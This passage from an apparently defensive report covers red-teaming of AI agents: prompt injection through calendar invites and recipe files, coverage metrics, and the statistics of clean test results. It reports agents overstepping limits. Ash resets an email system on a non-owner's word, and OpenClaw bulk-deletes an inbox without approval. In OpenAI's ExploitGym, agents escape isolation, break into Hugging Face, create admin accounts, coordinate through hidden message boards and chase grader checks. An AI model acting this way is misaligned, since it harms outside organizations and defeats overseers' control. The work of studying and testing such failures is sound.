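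The agents could also rewrite their own memory and operating instructions, and OpenClaw included the main instruction files in the model's context on every turn. A stranger's remark, once saved to those files, could therefore later look like one of the agent's own settings. A laboratory test that starts every attempt with a clean memory would miss this problem.

At the insurer, scanned letters from customers might go into the same folder as notes from claims staff. Anyone who gave the agent access to "internal documents" would then also give it text written by people outside the company.

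### Changes after release

Software changes affected the attacks by Block's red team. ZenML reports that, besides the update to the calendar extension, a model change caused some attacks that had worked in rehearsal to fail the next day. The team concluded that it should rehearse and attack on the same day where possible. Defenders should therefore consider that a failed attack may be due more to that week's software than to their safeguards.

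Goose's minor version number rose by 36 in about nine months, or roughly once a week, from version 1.25 on February 23, 2026 (goose, 2026) to version 1.61.1 on November 26 (Releasebot, *goose Release Notes*, 2026). A yearly exercise would therefore test about one version in fifty.

Some of these versions strengthened the safeguards. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees Goose, describes a feature in version 1.36, extended in 1.37, that can block an action before Goose carries it out. But CraftedSignal, a feed of security warnings, lists a flaw in version 1.37.0, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, that let Goose run commands contained in a recipe file without the necessary checks. Block had repaired the recipe feature after Pale Fire, which took place too early to test this version. CraftedSignal names only 1.37.0, but the flaw may also have existed in older versions and escaped the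 red team. In either case, recipes needed testing again after the repair.

An update can weaken oversight even when it fixes a fault. In the first part of *Agents of Chaos*, tasks the agents had scheduled for themselves often failed to run. A person usually had to notice the failure and restart the task, so somebody was looking at what the agent did. An OpenClaw update on February 10 fixed the fault, and scheduled tasks could then run without anyone intervening.

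### Human approval that does not work

In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a made-up password secret, and later to delete the email about it. The researcher was not Ash's owner. Ash had no tool for deleting an email, so it looked for alternatives and eventually suggested resetting its entire email setup. It asked the researcher twice to confirm, and the researcher approved both times. Ash then reset the setup and lost access to its mail.

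Ash asked for approval as often as it should have, but it asked the wrong person, so the owner of the email system never got to decide whether to reset it. The reset may not even have protected the secret, because nobody had properly checked that the information was gone.

Approval can also carry over to a situation the approver never saw. Goose users can import saved sessions from elsewhere. According to Releasebot, until a fix in November 2026, an imported session could include earlier approvals for tool use, so Goose might run a tool as soon as the session loaded.

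Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the AI assistant OpenClaw suddenly began deleting emails in bulk from the inbox of Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI safety, who couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. Yue had told the assistant to suggest deletions and wait for approval, and it had behaved well with that instruction on a small practice inbox. Yue's explanation was that the real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation and lost the instruction in the process. The practice inbox was too small to trigger this fault. A rule in the mail system requiring approval for bulk deletion would not have depended on the model's memory.

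Even the right person, asked at the right time, may approve something harmful. Evidence about how often employees approve a hijacked agent's actions is scarce, but hospitals and other large employers have tested for years how staff respond to deceptive emails. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) covers eight months of simulated phishing of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health. The hospital randomly assigned the employees to five groups and sent each employee one fake email a month. Four groups each saw a different kind of training whenever they clicked on a link, and the fifth, the control group, saw only an error page.

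On average, training lowered the failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email made a far bigger difference:

| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

An organization that sent the vacation email in January and the login email in June would record a large improvement even if nobody had learned anything. Ho and colleagues therefore insist on a control group, which few organizations include in their own phishing tests.

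The effect is small partly because most people don't click in any given month, so they never see the training. Of those who did see it, more than half left the page within ten seconds. Employees who completed interactive training were 19 percent less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish such exercises may be more careful to begin with.

By the eighth month, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once. If everyone had been equally likely to fall for each email, the figure would have been about 66 percent. The clicks were therefore spread widely among the staff rather than confined to a few careless people.

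Clicking on a link is different from approving an agent's action. These figures also don't measure the risk from real phishing, because the hospital had told its email filters to let the fake messages through. Still, the insurer should not expect much from training its clerk each time a harmful draft gets through. The restriction on the agent's lookup tool protects customers even when the clerk misses something.

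### Alerts that nobody acts on

Detection was the part of Pale Fire that went well for Block, although the company reports only that it happened "shortly" after the final attack. Most published failures involve records that nobody examined in time, and there is less evidence about alerts that somebody saw and ignored.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. It found three break-ins, and Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* reports that the earliest dated from April. The evidence had therefore been in Anthropic's transcripts for roughly three months, a result that breach and attack simulation would categorize as "logged." The OpenAI incident continued for days. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, describes OpenAI's agents as coordinating the attack through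 an unauthorized shared message board.

Agents make alerts harder to interpret. Field Effect, a security company, found a real case, closely resembling Pale Fire, in which the coding agent Cursor ran commands that led to data-stealing malware on a Mac. A suspicious pattern of commands revealed the attack, but the same pattern is often harmless because coding agents routinely download scripts and read many files in quick succession.

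Safeguards can also block harmless activity. In an example from Sophos, an agent operating a web browser decrypted saved login details, and a rule meant to catch credential theft blocked it. Sophos judged the activity almost certainly harmless, but also thought the rule was right to fire. A security team that sees this alert every day will either spend much of its time investigating harmless activity or start dismissing the alert. At the company Block, open-source detectors for prompt injection also raised too many false alarms. ZenML reports that Block got better results from its own classifier, followed by a language model that examined the suspicious cases more closely.

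In early 2026, a METR tester with inside access spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's own agents. The tester found several gaps, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

The insurer can also use simulated attacks to measure how quickly people respond. It should record both when the first alert appeared and when somebody stopped the agent, since an alert at 2 a.m. achieves little if nobody reads it until 9 a.m. It also needs to count the attacks that nobody noticed. If its staff stop six out of ten simulated attacks in an average of 20 minutes and never discover the other four, reporting only the 20-minute average would leave out the worst results.

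### Could a laboratory have found these failures?

No published study appears to have run both laboratory tests and tests inside an organization on the same deployment, with comparable attackers and effort. The ARTEMIS researchers used a benchmark and a live network, but the benchmark wasn't a copy of the network. OpenAI rehearsed its attack on the vending-machine agent in a simulation, but published too little about the attempts to compare the simulation with the real attack. The claim that tests inside organizations find more therefore rests on individual cases, and interesting cases are more likely to be published.

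Pale Fire comes closest to comparing the two settings, since the team rehearsed its attacks before using them in the company. The first attack worked better in rehearsal, so an unrealistic test can exaggerate a danger as well as miss one. Similarly, laboratory studies of phishing training mostly found that it helped, while the hospital trial found only a small benefit. Ho and colleagues suggest that the missing control groups in earlier workplace studies may explain part of this disagreement, so laboratory conditions may not explain all of it.

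A good replica could probably have found many of the failures described here:

| Failure | Could a replica have found it? |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary access to commands or document sharing | Yes, and a review of the settings might have been enough |
| Calendar events that carry instructions to Goose | Yes, if the replica's calendar accepted invitations from outside |
| Recipes with too much authority | Yes, but not whether employees would open one |
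| A flaw introduced by an update | Only if the replica received the same update |
| Approval from the wrong person | Yes, if the replica included several users |
| Approval without proper attention | Only with real employees doing their normal work |
| Unread alerts and records | It could show whether an alert appeared, but not whether anyone responded |

The advantage of testing inside an organization is therefore smaller than the list of cases suggests. For software faults, much of the advantage comes from knowing which products are connected and what permissions they have, and a company can reproduce both in a replica. Employees and their habits are much harder to reproduce. Companies can also use live tests to find where the replica is wrong, as Block did with the limit on invitations.

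Some of the examples came from ordinary use rather than tests. OpenAI told IT Brief UK that evaluations before release remain essential, but "deployment reveals behaviors they miss." The company had limited its model to internal use and fixed gaps before expanding access. This is a good argument for gradual release but weaker evidence for simulated attacks, because nobody had planted the stuck programs.

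Laboratory tests can make far more attempts than tests inside organizations. Block's first campaign sent about 250 invitations in five days, and many recipients may never have asked Goose about their calendars. The public hijacking competition recorded more than 270,000 attempts. If an attack works once in a thousand attempts, 250 attempts have only about a 22 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so a tester could easily see no successes and wrongly conclude that the attack was impossible.

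A laboratory can also change one thing at a time. Block's team couldn't tell how much of its first failure came from the choice of model, the crowded calendars or the updated extension, because all of them varied at once. According to ZenML, the team later thought it should have built an automated system beforehand to try its attacks on different models and versions. A laboratory could also study Yue's accident without risking a real inbox. It could fill a practice inbox with 10,000 invented emails and run the agent a hundred times to measure how often it fails to ask before deleting.

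## Coverage and what a clean result means

If the agent asked before deleting in all hundred runs, it might still delete without asking in about 3 percent of cases. The runs would also give no evidence about anything the test left out, such as an inbox in another language. The attack success rate and coverage describe these gaps. Coverage is the share of a defined set of attacks, entry points, actions or safeguards that testing has exercised. A good figure on one measure doesn't make up for a poor figure on the other, because a company could try everything on its list once with weak attacks, or attack a single entry point 10,000 times and ignore the rest.

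### The choice of denominator

Coverage is a fraction, and the tester chooses the denominator.

Suppose the insurer lists four entry points for hostile text: emails, attachments, notes in claims records, and text that clerks paste into the chat window. The agent can take three kinds of action: looking up a record, drafting a reply, and requesting a refund. The testers sort attacks into five families: plain commands, impersonation of staff, hidden text, requests spread over several messages, and instructions meant to stay in the agent's memory. That makes 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 combinations. If the insurer tests 24 of them, its coverage is 40 percent.

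Only 20 of the 60 combinations involve refunds, so all 24 tests could come from the other 40. The insurer would then have no evidence about the one action that pays out money. Suppose too that it has six safeguards and three agents, and that it ran these tests on a replica of one agent, without the clerk. The same 24 tests would support all of these figures:

| What the insurer counts | Tested | Coverage |
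|---|---|---|
| Entry points | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Attack families | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| Kinds of action | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Safeguards (all but the refund cap and the clerk) | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Combinations | 24 of 60 | 40% |
| Agents in use | 1 of 3 | 33% |

Every row is accurate. A better set of 24 tests could include every possible pair, such as refunds with pasted text or pasted text with impersonation, but the figure for combinations would still be 40 percent.

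Some combinations may also make no sense. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, lists eight kinds of entry route and seven attacker goals, such as stealing data or running up costs, but links only 23 of the 56 possible pairs. A tester who had tried 12 of those 23 could report coverage of 21 percent or 52 percent, depending on whether the other 33 pairs count.

A count of agents in use misses any that employees have connected without telling the security team, so the reported coverage is too high.

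### Ticking off techniques

Many companies measure coverage against a published list. For ordinary networks, they usually use ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks. MITRE also publishes ATLAS, a similar catalogue for AI systems, and OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes lists of the main risks to language-model applications and agents.

The lists help a team notice what it has forgotten. OWASP's list has an entry for "unbounded consumption," which includes attacks that make an AI system run up huge bills. An insurer worried about medical records might never have thought of it. But a single entry can cover a very wide range of attacks. A team can tick off "prompt injection" after testing one planted email, although an attacker could use other words, another language or an attachment.

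The best evidence about checking techniques off a list comes from network security. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examined products from Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic as they stood in October 2022. These products use detection rules like the insurer's alert for bulk copying, and vendors label each rule with the ATT&CK techniques it should detect. The study counted a technique as covered if a product had at least one rule labeled with it.

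Splunk, Elastic and Carbon Black covered between 48 and 55 percent of the 191 techniques. The vendors gave many of their own rules low priority. When Virkud and colleagues counted only high-risk rules, coverage fell from 52 to 25 percent for Splunk and from 48 to 26 percent for Elastic. Carbon Black did not publish risk scores.

Every product left the same 53 techniques uncovered, often for good reason. For example, an attacker who researches a company on social media leaves no trace on the company's laptops. For other techniques, MITRE itself warns that the suggested detection methods don't work well. A vendor that insisted on 100 percent coverage would have to add rules that mostly produce false alarms.

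The labels were also inconsistent. The researchers found 37 threats, such as a particular piece of malware or a criminal group, for which at least two products had rules. For 19 of these threats, no two products had a technique label in common, and the products agreed completely on only one threat. In one case, Elastic and Splunk had nearly identical rules for suspicious use of the same Windows program. Elastic labeled the activity as an attacker communicating with a machine under their control, while Splunk labeled it as data theft. Either label is reasonable, but the two companies' customers would mark different techniques as covered for the same alert.

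The study's description of those products is now out of date, and labeling a rule with a technique doesn't show that anyone has tested the rule. A later paper, *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024), found further problems with technique counts. It analyzed MITRE's own product tests, found that products' ability to see the same technique varied widely from one round to another, and concluded that techniques are too broad a unit for measuring coverage.

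Coverage can also shrink without the percentage changing. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) followed nine years of changes to Sigma, a free public collection of detection rules. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which makes the rule ignore some harmless activity. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and about 87 percent were still in force three years later. Each exclusion may have been sensible, but the rules became narrower while the techniques they were meant to detect still counted as covered.

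Of the 329 techniques in the Sigma collection, 84 depended on a single rule. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found no sign that maintainers reviewed the exclusions on those rules first. Coverage figures can also change when a company's rules stay the same. In April 2026 Sigma moved to a new version of ATT&CK that renamed one tactic and split off part of it as a separate tactic, which could change the figures of any company that measures coverage by tactic.

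A high overall rate can hide thin coverage where it matters. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) found that ATT&CK gives detection guidance for 294 of the 333 techniques relevant to healthcare, or 88 percent. But techniques for the attacker's early research average fewer than one suggested data source each, compared with five for techniques used to get stolen data out.

A missing tick is more informative than a tick. If there is no tick for instructions hidden in the agent's memory, the insurer knows it hasn't tested for them at all. One test is enough for a tick, even though it covers only one attack of that kind.

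### Coverage in research on AI agents

A program branches wherever its code can go one way or another, and programmers have long measured testing by the share of those branches that tests have run. In *VeriGrey*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that this doesn't work well for agents, because the model makes most of the decisions. An agent may run the same code to read a file as to change one. They look instead for new sequences of tool use. At the insurer, one sequence would be reading an email, looking up the sender and drafting a reply. A different and more worrying sequence would include looking up a second customer before drafting the reply.

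*AgentAssay* proposes five measures of coverage for agents:

- the share of available tools that the agent used during testing
- the share of possible decision paths that it followed
- the variety of situations, or states, that it reached
- the share of the tools' limits that testing approached, such as refunds of £0 and £50
- the share of intended language models that testers tried

The paper combines the five measures with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the fifth root. A low score counts for more than it would in an ordinary average, and a zero on any measure makes the total zero. An agent with 90 percent on four measures and 10 percent on the fifth scores 58 percent overall, compared with an ordinary average of 74 percent.

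Some of these denominators are much more certain than others. Anyone can count the agent's tools, but the score for states depends on a constant that someone sets from experience, so changing that constant could change the score without any new tests. *AgentAssay* also acknowledges that a tool counts as covered after one trivial use. The measures apply to any kind of test, so ordinary customer requests could produce a high score without any attacks.

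Other researchers count variety without knowing the total possible. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) reports that its test generator produced about 2.5 times as many kinds of harmful outcome as simpler methods, and about twice the variety of tool sequences. This is good evidence that the generator is more varied, but nobody knows what share of the possible outcomes it reached.

"Coverage" can even mean nearly the opposite of what a customer would expect. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, count a threat category as covered only if their software found a failure in it. They report full coverage of six categories, meaning the model failed in all six. A model that resisted every attack would have a coverage of zero. Finding failures in every category is a reasonable goal for attack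 software, but a customer would probably take "100 percent coverage" in a security report as good news.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, tried to measure what existing tests miss. They turned the cases in three safety benchmarks into short rules, such as checking a particular detail before acting. They gave an agent the rules from one benchmark, then put it in new situations with the same tools. If the agent still did something unsafe, they counted the situation as a gap in the benchmark.

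These situations involved ordinary users making vague or hurried requests, not attackers. In one, the agent replied to the correct email about an invoice but took the payment link from a different, possibly malicious email. The benchmarks missed more than 20 percent of unsafe behavior in the headline result, but the figures for individual settings ranged from about 6 to 78 percent.

Part of that range comes from the agent's underlying model. In the email setting of one benchmark, 56 percent of the new situations exposed a gap with GPT-4o-mini but only 10 percent with GPT-5. The benchmark was equally complete in both cases, so the measure must also reflect how well each model applies the rules. As Chen and colleagues generated more situations, the share that exposed gaps rose and then leveled off. They treat completeness as a curve and do not claim to have found every gap. The plateau may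 only mean that their generator had stopped producing new kinds of situations.

### What a clean result rules out

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends measuring coverage first and performance second, because they have different denominators. Suppose testers simulate 100 data thefts, only 50 leave a record, and the alert system catches 45 of those. The system caught 90 percent of the recorded thefts but 45 percent of all the thefts. From the 90 percent figure alone, the insurer would not know that half of the thefts left no record.

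If 100 independent attempts all fail, the best estimate of the success rate is zero, but the true rate could easily be higher. If it were 3 percent, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The 95 percent upper limit is therefore about 3 percent, the highest rate that the result doesn't rule out at that level of confidence. When every attempt fails, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

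The limit matters more when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. At 2 percent per attempt, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A test of 100 attempts on the same agent would still find no failures about 13 percent of the time.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper limit per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, at that limit |
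|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The last column is a worst case, and the true risk may be far lower. But an insurer that expects persistent attackers would need thousands of clean attempts to rule out a serious risk by testing alone. It could instead put a hard limit on what a successful attack can do, which is usually cheaper.

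Published comparisons sometimes ignore the number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier study in which a new jailbreak succeeded 89 percent of the time and an established one 31 percent. The new method generated 392 responses to each harmful request and submitted the most promising for judging, while the established method generated only one. With 392 independent attempts, a 1 percent chance of success on each gives a 98 percent chance of at least one success.

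Chouldechova and colleagues then tried repeating harmful requests to a model from the same family, Llama 2, at a higher randomness setting. Within 50 attempts, 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once. The best sophisticated jailbreak in another study had reached 88 percent on that model. The judges in the two experiments weren't identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the sophisticated method may have added very little beyond repetition.

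Small changes over time are also hard to interpret. Suppose 2 of 200 attacks succeed in October and 6 of 200 in November. The rate has tripled, but a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 28 percent of the time even if nothing had changed. The insurer should investigate the six successful attacks, since each is a real failure, but it can't yet conclude that the agent has become easier to attack. If 20 of 2,000 attacks had succeeded in October and 60 of 2,000 in November, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

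*AgentAssay* uses three possible verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. It estimates that detecting a drop of 10 percentage points takes about 100 runs of each scenario. A set of 50 scenarios would therefore need 5,000 runs, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per run. Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear reduced the number of runs by 78 percent in the paper's experiments. Testers have to plan for early stopping in advance, because if they keep checking an ordinary test and stop when the result looks good, they will pass too many bad agents.

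### Attempts that are not independent

These calculations assume that each attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier ones. Adaptive attackers break that assumption. In *SIRAJ*, the attacking model reads a record of the agent's actions in earlier attempts, analyzes why those attempts failed and writes a new version. Its third attempt may be much more likely to succeed than its first. If the insurer measures a 2 percent success rate for first attempts and uses the formula to predict the result of 50 attempts, it could badly underestimate such an attacker's chance of success.

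Repeating the same attacks causes the opposite problem. Suppose one in ten attack emails works every time and the rest never do. A tester who picks five emails at random and sends each 20 times has made 100 attempts, but has a 59 percent chance of picking no email that works. A tester who sends 100 different emails once each would almost certainly find one. The first tester has good evidence about five emails but little about the rest, so should not apply the 3 percent limit to attacks in general.

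Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related effect when they varied how randomly the Llama models chose their words. Over most of the range, the average success rate of a single attempt stayed at roughly 20 percent, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with the randomness. More requests had moved from almost no chance of success to a small one, which barely changed the average but greatly helped an attacker with 49 attempts. Testers should therefore publish results for each attack as well as the overall average.

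### Errors by automated judges

A model that judges whether attacks succeeded can miss a success or count a failure as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems in which 50 percent of attacks succeed on each. The judge is right 80 percent of the time on both, yet it reports a success rate of 46 percent for one and 60 percent for the other.

The difference comes from the mix of errors. On the first system, the judge might recognize 76 percent of the successes and wrongly count 16 percent of the failures as successes. On the second, those rates might be 90 and 30 percent. Real judges' error rates also vary between models. Researchers in an earlier study noticed that their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

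Counting failed attacks as successes distorts the results most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks on the insurer's agent succeed. The judge recognizes 18 of them, but also counts 3 percent of the 980 failed attacks, or about 29, as successes. It reports 47 successes, a rate of 4.7 percent instead of 2 percent, and most of the attacks it reports as successful actually failed.

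If testers know how often the judge makes each kind of error, they can correct the total. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to correct estimates from imperfect screening tests:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The judge's sensitivity, the share of real successes it recognizes, is 0.90. Its specificity, the share of failures it rejects, is 0.97. The corrected rate is (0.047 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.87, or about 2 percent, as expected.

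Testers usually estimate those two figures from a sample that people have labeled by hand. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting a confidence interval with the corrected rate. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can be misleading when testers measure the judge's errors on one model and apply them to another. Suppose the insurer switches to a new model, on which the judge wrongly counts only 1 percent of failed attacks as successes. If 20 of 1,000 attacks still succeed, the judge will report about 28 successes. The old correction turns this into a rate slightly below zero, and the insurer concludes that no attacks succeeded.

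Changing the judge can also raise or lower the result. When Chen and colleagues replaced their judge, the share of situations that exposed gaps fell from 56 to 46 percent for email and rose from 38 to 44 percent for banking. With either judge, their method found more gaps than the alternatives, so the comparison between methods was more reliable than the percentages.

The insurer's code words avoid most of these problems. Where the insurer needs a model as a judge, a person should check every reported success and a random sample of the reported failures. Checking only the successes would remove false alarms but never reveal the attacks the judge missed.

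### Estimating the flaws nobody found

Test results can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose two teams test the insurer's agent separately. One finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with 4 in common, so together they found 18. The second team found 4 of the first team's 12, or one-third. If it also found one-third of all the flaws, the agent has 30 in total, 12 of which neither team found.

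The general formula is *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the teams' totals and *m* is the number that both teams found. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations, and software engineers have applied it to code and design reviews since the early 1990s.

The estimate is fragile with such small numbers. One more flaw in common would lower it to 24, and one fewer would raise it to 40.

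The estimate also assumes that the teams work independently. Suppose both teams start with the same scanning tool, which leads them to the same easy flaws. They still find 12 and 10 flaws, but now they have 8 in common. The estimate falls to 15, of which they have found 14, so only one flaw seems to remain when 16 of the agent's 30 flaws are still undiscovered.

Teams with different tools can have the same problem if they learned from the same published attacks or if some flaws are simply easier to find. Two AI attackers built on the same model probably share many blind spots too. But if one team examines emails and the other payments, they will find few of the same flaws and the estimate will be too high.

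Someone also has to decide when two findings count as the same flaw. This is difficult with prompt injection because ten different emails might exploit one weakness. The teams' findings may not overlap at all when compared by email, but may overlap almost completely when compared by cause, such as a lookup tool with too much access.

*AgentAssay* uses a related method, the Chao1 estimator from ecology, to estimate how many decision paths an agent could follow. If testers have seen *d* different paths, *f*₁ of them exactly once and *f*₂ exactly twice, the estimated total is *d* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂). When many paths have appeared only once, testers have probably missed others. For example, if the insurer's agent has followed 30 different paths, 12 of them once and 6 of them twice, the estimated total is 30 + 144/12 = 42, so estimated path coverage is 71 percent.

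If the next test reveals one more new path, the estimated total rises to about 45 and coverage falls to 69 percent, even though the insurer has tested more. *AgentAssay* acknowledges that this can happen, so a small drop in path coverage isn't necessarily bad news. Ecologists generally treat Chao1 as an estimate of the minimum number of species, because it can't account for those that are almost impossible to find. It can miss very rare paths for the same reason, and an attacker may be looking for those.

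The ARTEMIS study suggests that even a large team can miss many flaws. Only one or two of the ten professionals found most of the vulnerabilities, so by the same reasoning as Chao1, the network probably had many more that no one found. The testers' findings might have overlapped more if they had had more time, though. Estimates of this kind also leave out flaws that none of the testers has the skill to find.

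### Reporting the result

If the insurer's security team runs ten different attacks in each of the 24 combinations it has chosen and all 240 fail, the team could truthfully tell the board, "We tested 100 percent of entry points and found no successful attacks."

In an honest report, the team would say that it tested one of three agents, on a replica, in the last week of November. It would give the versions of the model and the instructions, and explain that software wrote the attacks in advance and did not adapt them. Each attack ran once, and ordinary code checked whether it succeeded. If the attacks were a fair sample of those 24 combinations, the success rate across them is probably below about 1.2 percent. The team has no evidence about the clerk and no results for the other 36 combinations, which include every attempt to obtain a refund.

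An honest report of a clean result is longer and less reassuring, but a director who reads it will probably ask about refunds. If some attacks succeed, the report should also describe the worst one and how long the staff took to notice it, since an average could hide both.

The team should keep a detailed record of each attempt so that it can later recalculate the figures by the same method as a new test. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. They also recommend checking that the test cases are relevant. In one published set of ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged that only one clearly did.

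### When the figure becomes a target

A measure often becomes less useful once people have a reason to improve it. ATT&CK coverage was already at risk of this when Virkud and colleagues studied it. In a 2020 survey they cite, 57 percent of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge how well their products worked. At least 19 vendors had mentioned it in their marketing. A company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers took 90 percent coverage to mean "90% secure." MITRE advises against this use and tells people not to shout "Bingo" when they cover a technique.

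The three vendors could have inflated their coverage figures further by writing a poor rule for every technique, but each left around half of the techniques uncovered. Virkud and colleagues attribute these gaps to techniques that don't suit the kind of rule the vendors write, not to negligence. One vendor's marketing staff even welcomed the study as a counterweight to the emphasis on coverage.

A manager at the insurer might promise the board 90 percent coverage by spring. The team would then be tempted to test the easiest combinations first and leave refunds until last. It could also remove refunds from the list, arguing that the payment system has its own tests. That would cut the list from 60 combinations to 40 and raise coverage from 40 to 60 percent without any new tests.

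A target for the success rate is just as easy to meet. If 3 of 100 attacks succeed, testers can lower the rate to 1 percent by adding 200 attacks that are unrelated to insurance and that the agent always ignores. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) similarly argue that testers should attack a bank's chatbot with requests about banking. They recommend reporting results for relevant and irrelevant attacks separately.

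Easy tests are less likely to score well under mutation testing, another method that *AgentAssay* adapts from ordinary software. Testers damage a copy of the agent, such as by deleting an instruction or removing a tool, and check whether the tests detect the damage. The score is the share of damaged versions that the tests detect. Because an agent's behavior varies from run to run, a version counts as detected only if the results change by more than chance would explain.

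Google compared attacks with and without a defense to see whether the defense worked. The same method can show whether tests would detect a missing safeguard. For example, the insurer could remove the £50 refund cap from its replica and rerun the 24 tests. All of them would still pass, because none involves a refund.

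## Risks of automated attack tools

Removing the refund cap is harmless only if the replica can't pay anyone. If an engineer copied the live system's bank connection along with its other settings, the test could send out real money. With a fixed list of 24 attacks, someone can read each one beforehand and consider what might go wrong. An automated attacker writes new attacks as it runs, and more capable ones can also search networks, run programs and use any password they find. A careless setup is therefore more dangerous with an automated attacker than with a fixed list.

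### Damage to the tested organization

The simplest accident an automated attack tool can cause is overloading a system. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, on July 4, 2026, AI agents in the company's hacking evaluations used an internal service so heavily that it stopped working. The service supplied software packages to OpenAI's research computers, and nobody had asked the agents to attack it. Live supervision, as in the ARTEMIS study, can catch such problems early.

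A test can also leave changes behind. When OpenAI's staff cleaned up later that month, they removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used to exchange messages, and began rebuilding a whole cluster of computers. OpenAI also found that agents had opened public entry points that may have exposed a small part of its internal network to the internet. Later intruders can use such leftovers. On July 19, agents in one run regained administrator access with material left by agents in earlier runs.

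Exposed records are harder to put right, because people who have seen them may remember them. In the most serious case from its July 2026 review, Anthropic found that a Claude model had taken credentials from a real company and reached several hundred rows of its production data. The exercise was supposed to involve an invented company, but the company's name matched a real web address, and the test machines had internet access by mistake. The insurer could make the same mistake by adding a made-up garage to its replica without checking whether a real garage owns the web address.

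The published remedies mostly concern containment. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network restrictions, so that a single failure should not let an agent out. Anthropic concluded that carefully checking every route to the internet before the evaluations, and monitoring the logs during them, would have helped it find its mistake sooner.

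The insurer's nightly test needs less than that because it already uses invented customers and a replica that resets after each run. The main additions would be to disconnect the bank and cap the number of messages per minute. The insurer should also practice stopping a test halfway, since an untested stop button may not work.

It is hard to know how often ordinary security tests do damage, because companies have little reason to announce that they broke their own systems. These cases became public mainly because other organizations were affected.

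### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Most of the harmful activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale, played a smaller part.

OpenAI had left out the classifiers that normally stop its models from doing dangerous hacking, to measure the most they could do. The evaluation also lacked the standing instructions that customers' versions receive, the second model that reviews risky actions in Codex, and the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Leaving out the monitors is harder to justify, because they can watch an agent without lowering its score, and OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and on most internal use of its coding agents.

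This left the isolation of the test environment as the main barrier, and the agents got past it. Agents stuck on their tasks inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and broke in to look for them. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets for Hugging Face's users, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator control of one group of servers. OpenAI (2026) later added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

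Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets.

The agents gained nothing on the evaluation. Most already had the answers to their tasks but kept going because they had read online that the grader would also check how they got the answers. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

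OpenAI took a long time to recognize what was happening:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff decide that the run can continue |
| July 4–6 | The overloaded service fails. Responders find that someone has gained administrator access, and repair it |
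| July 7 | Hacking evaluations resume |
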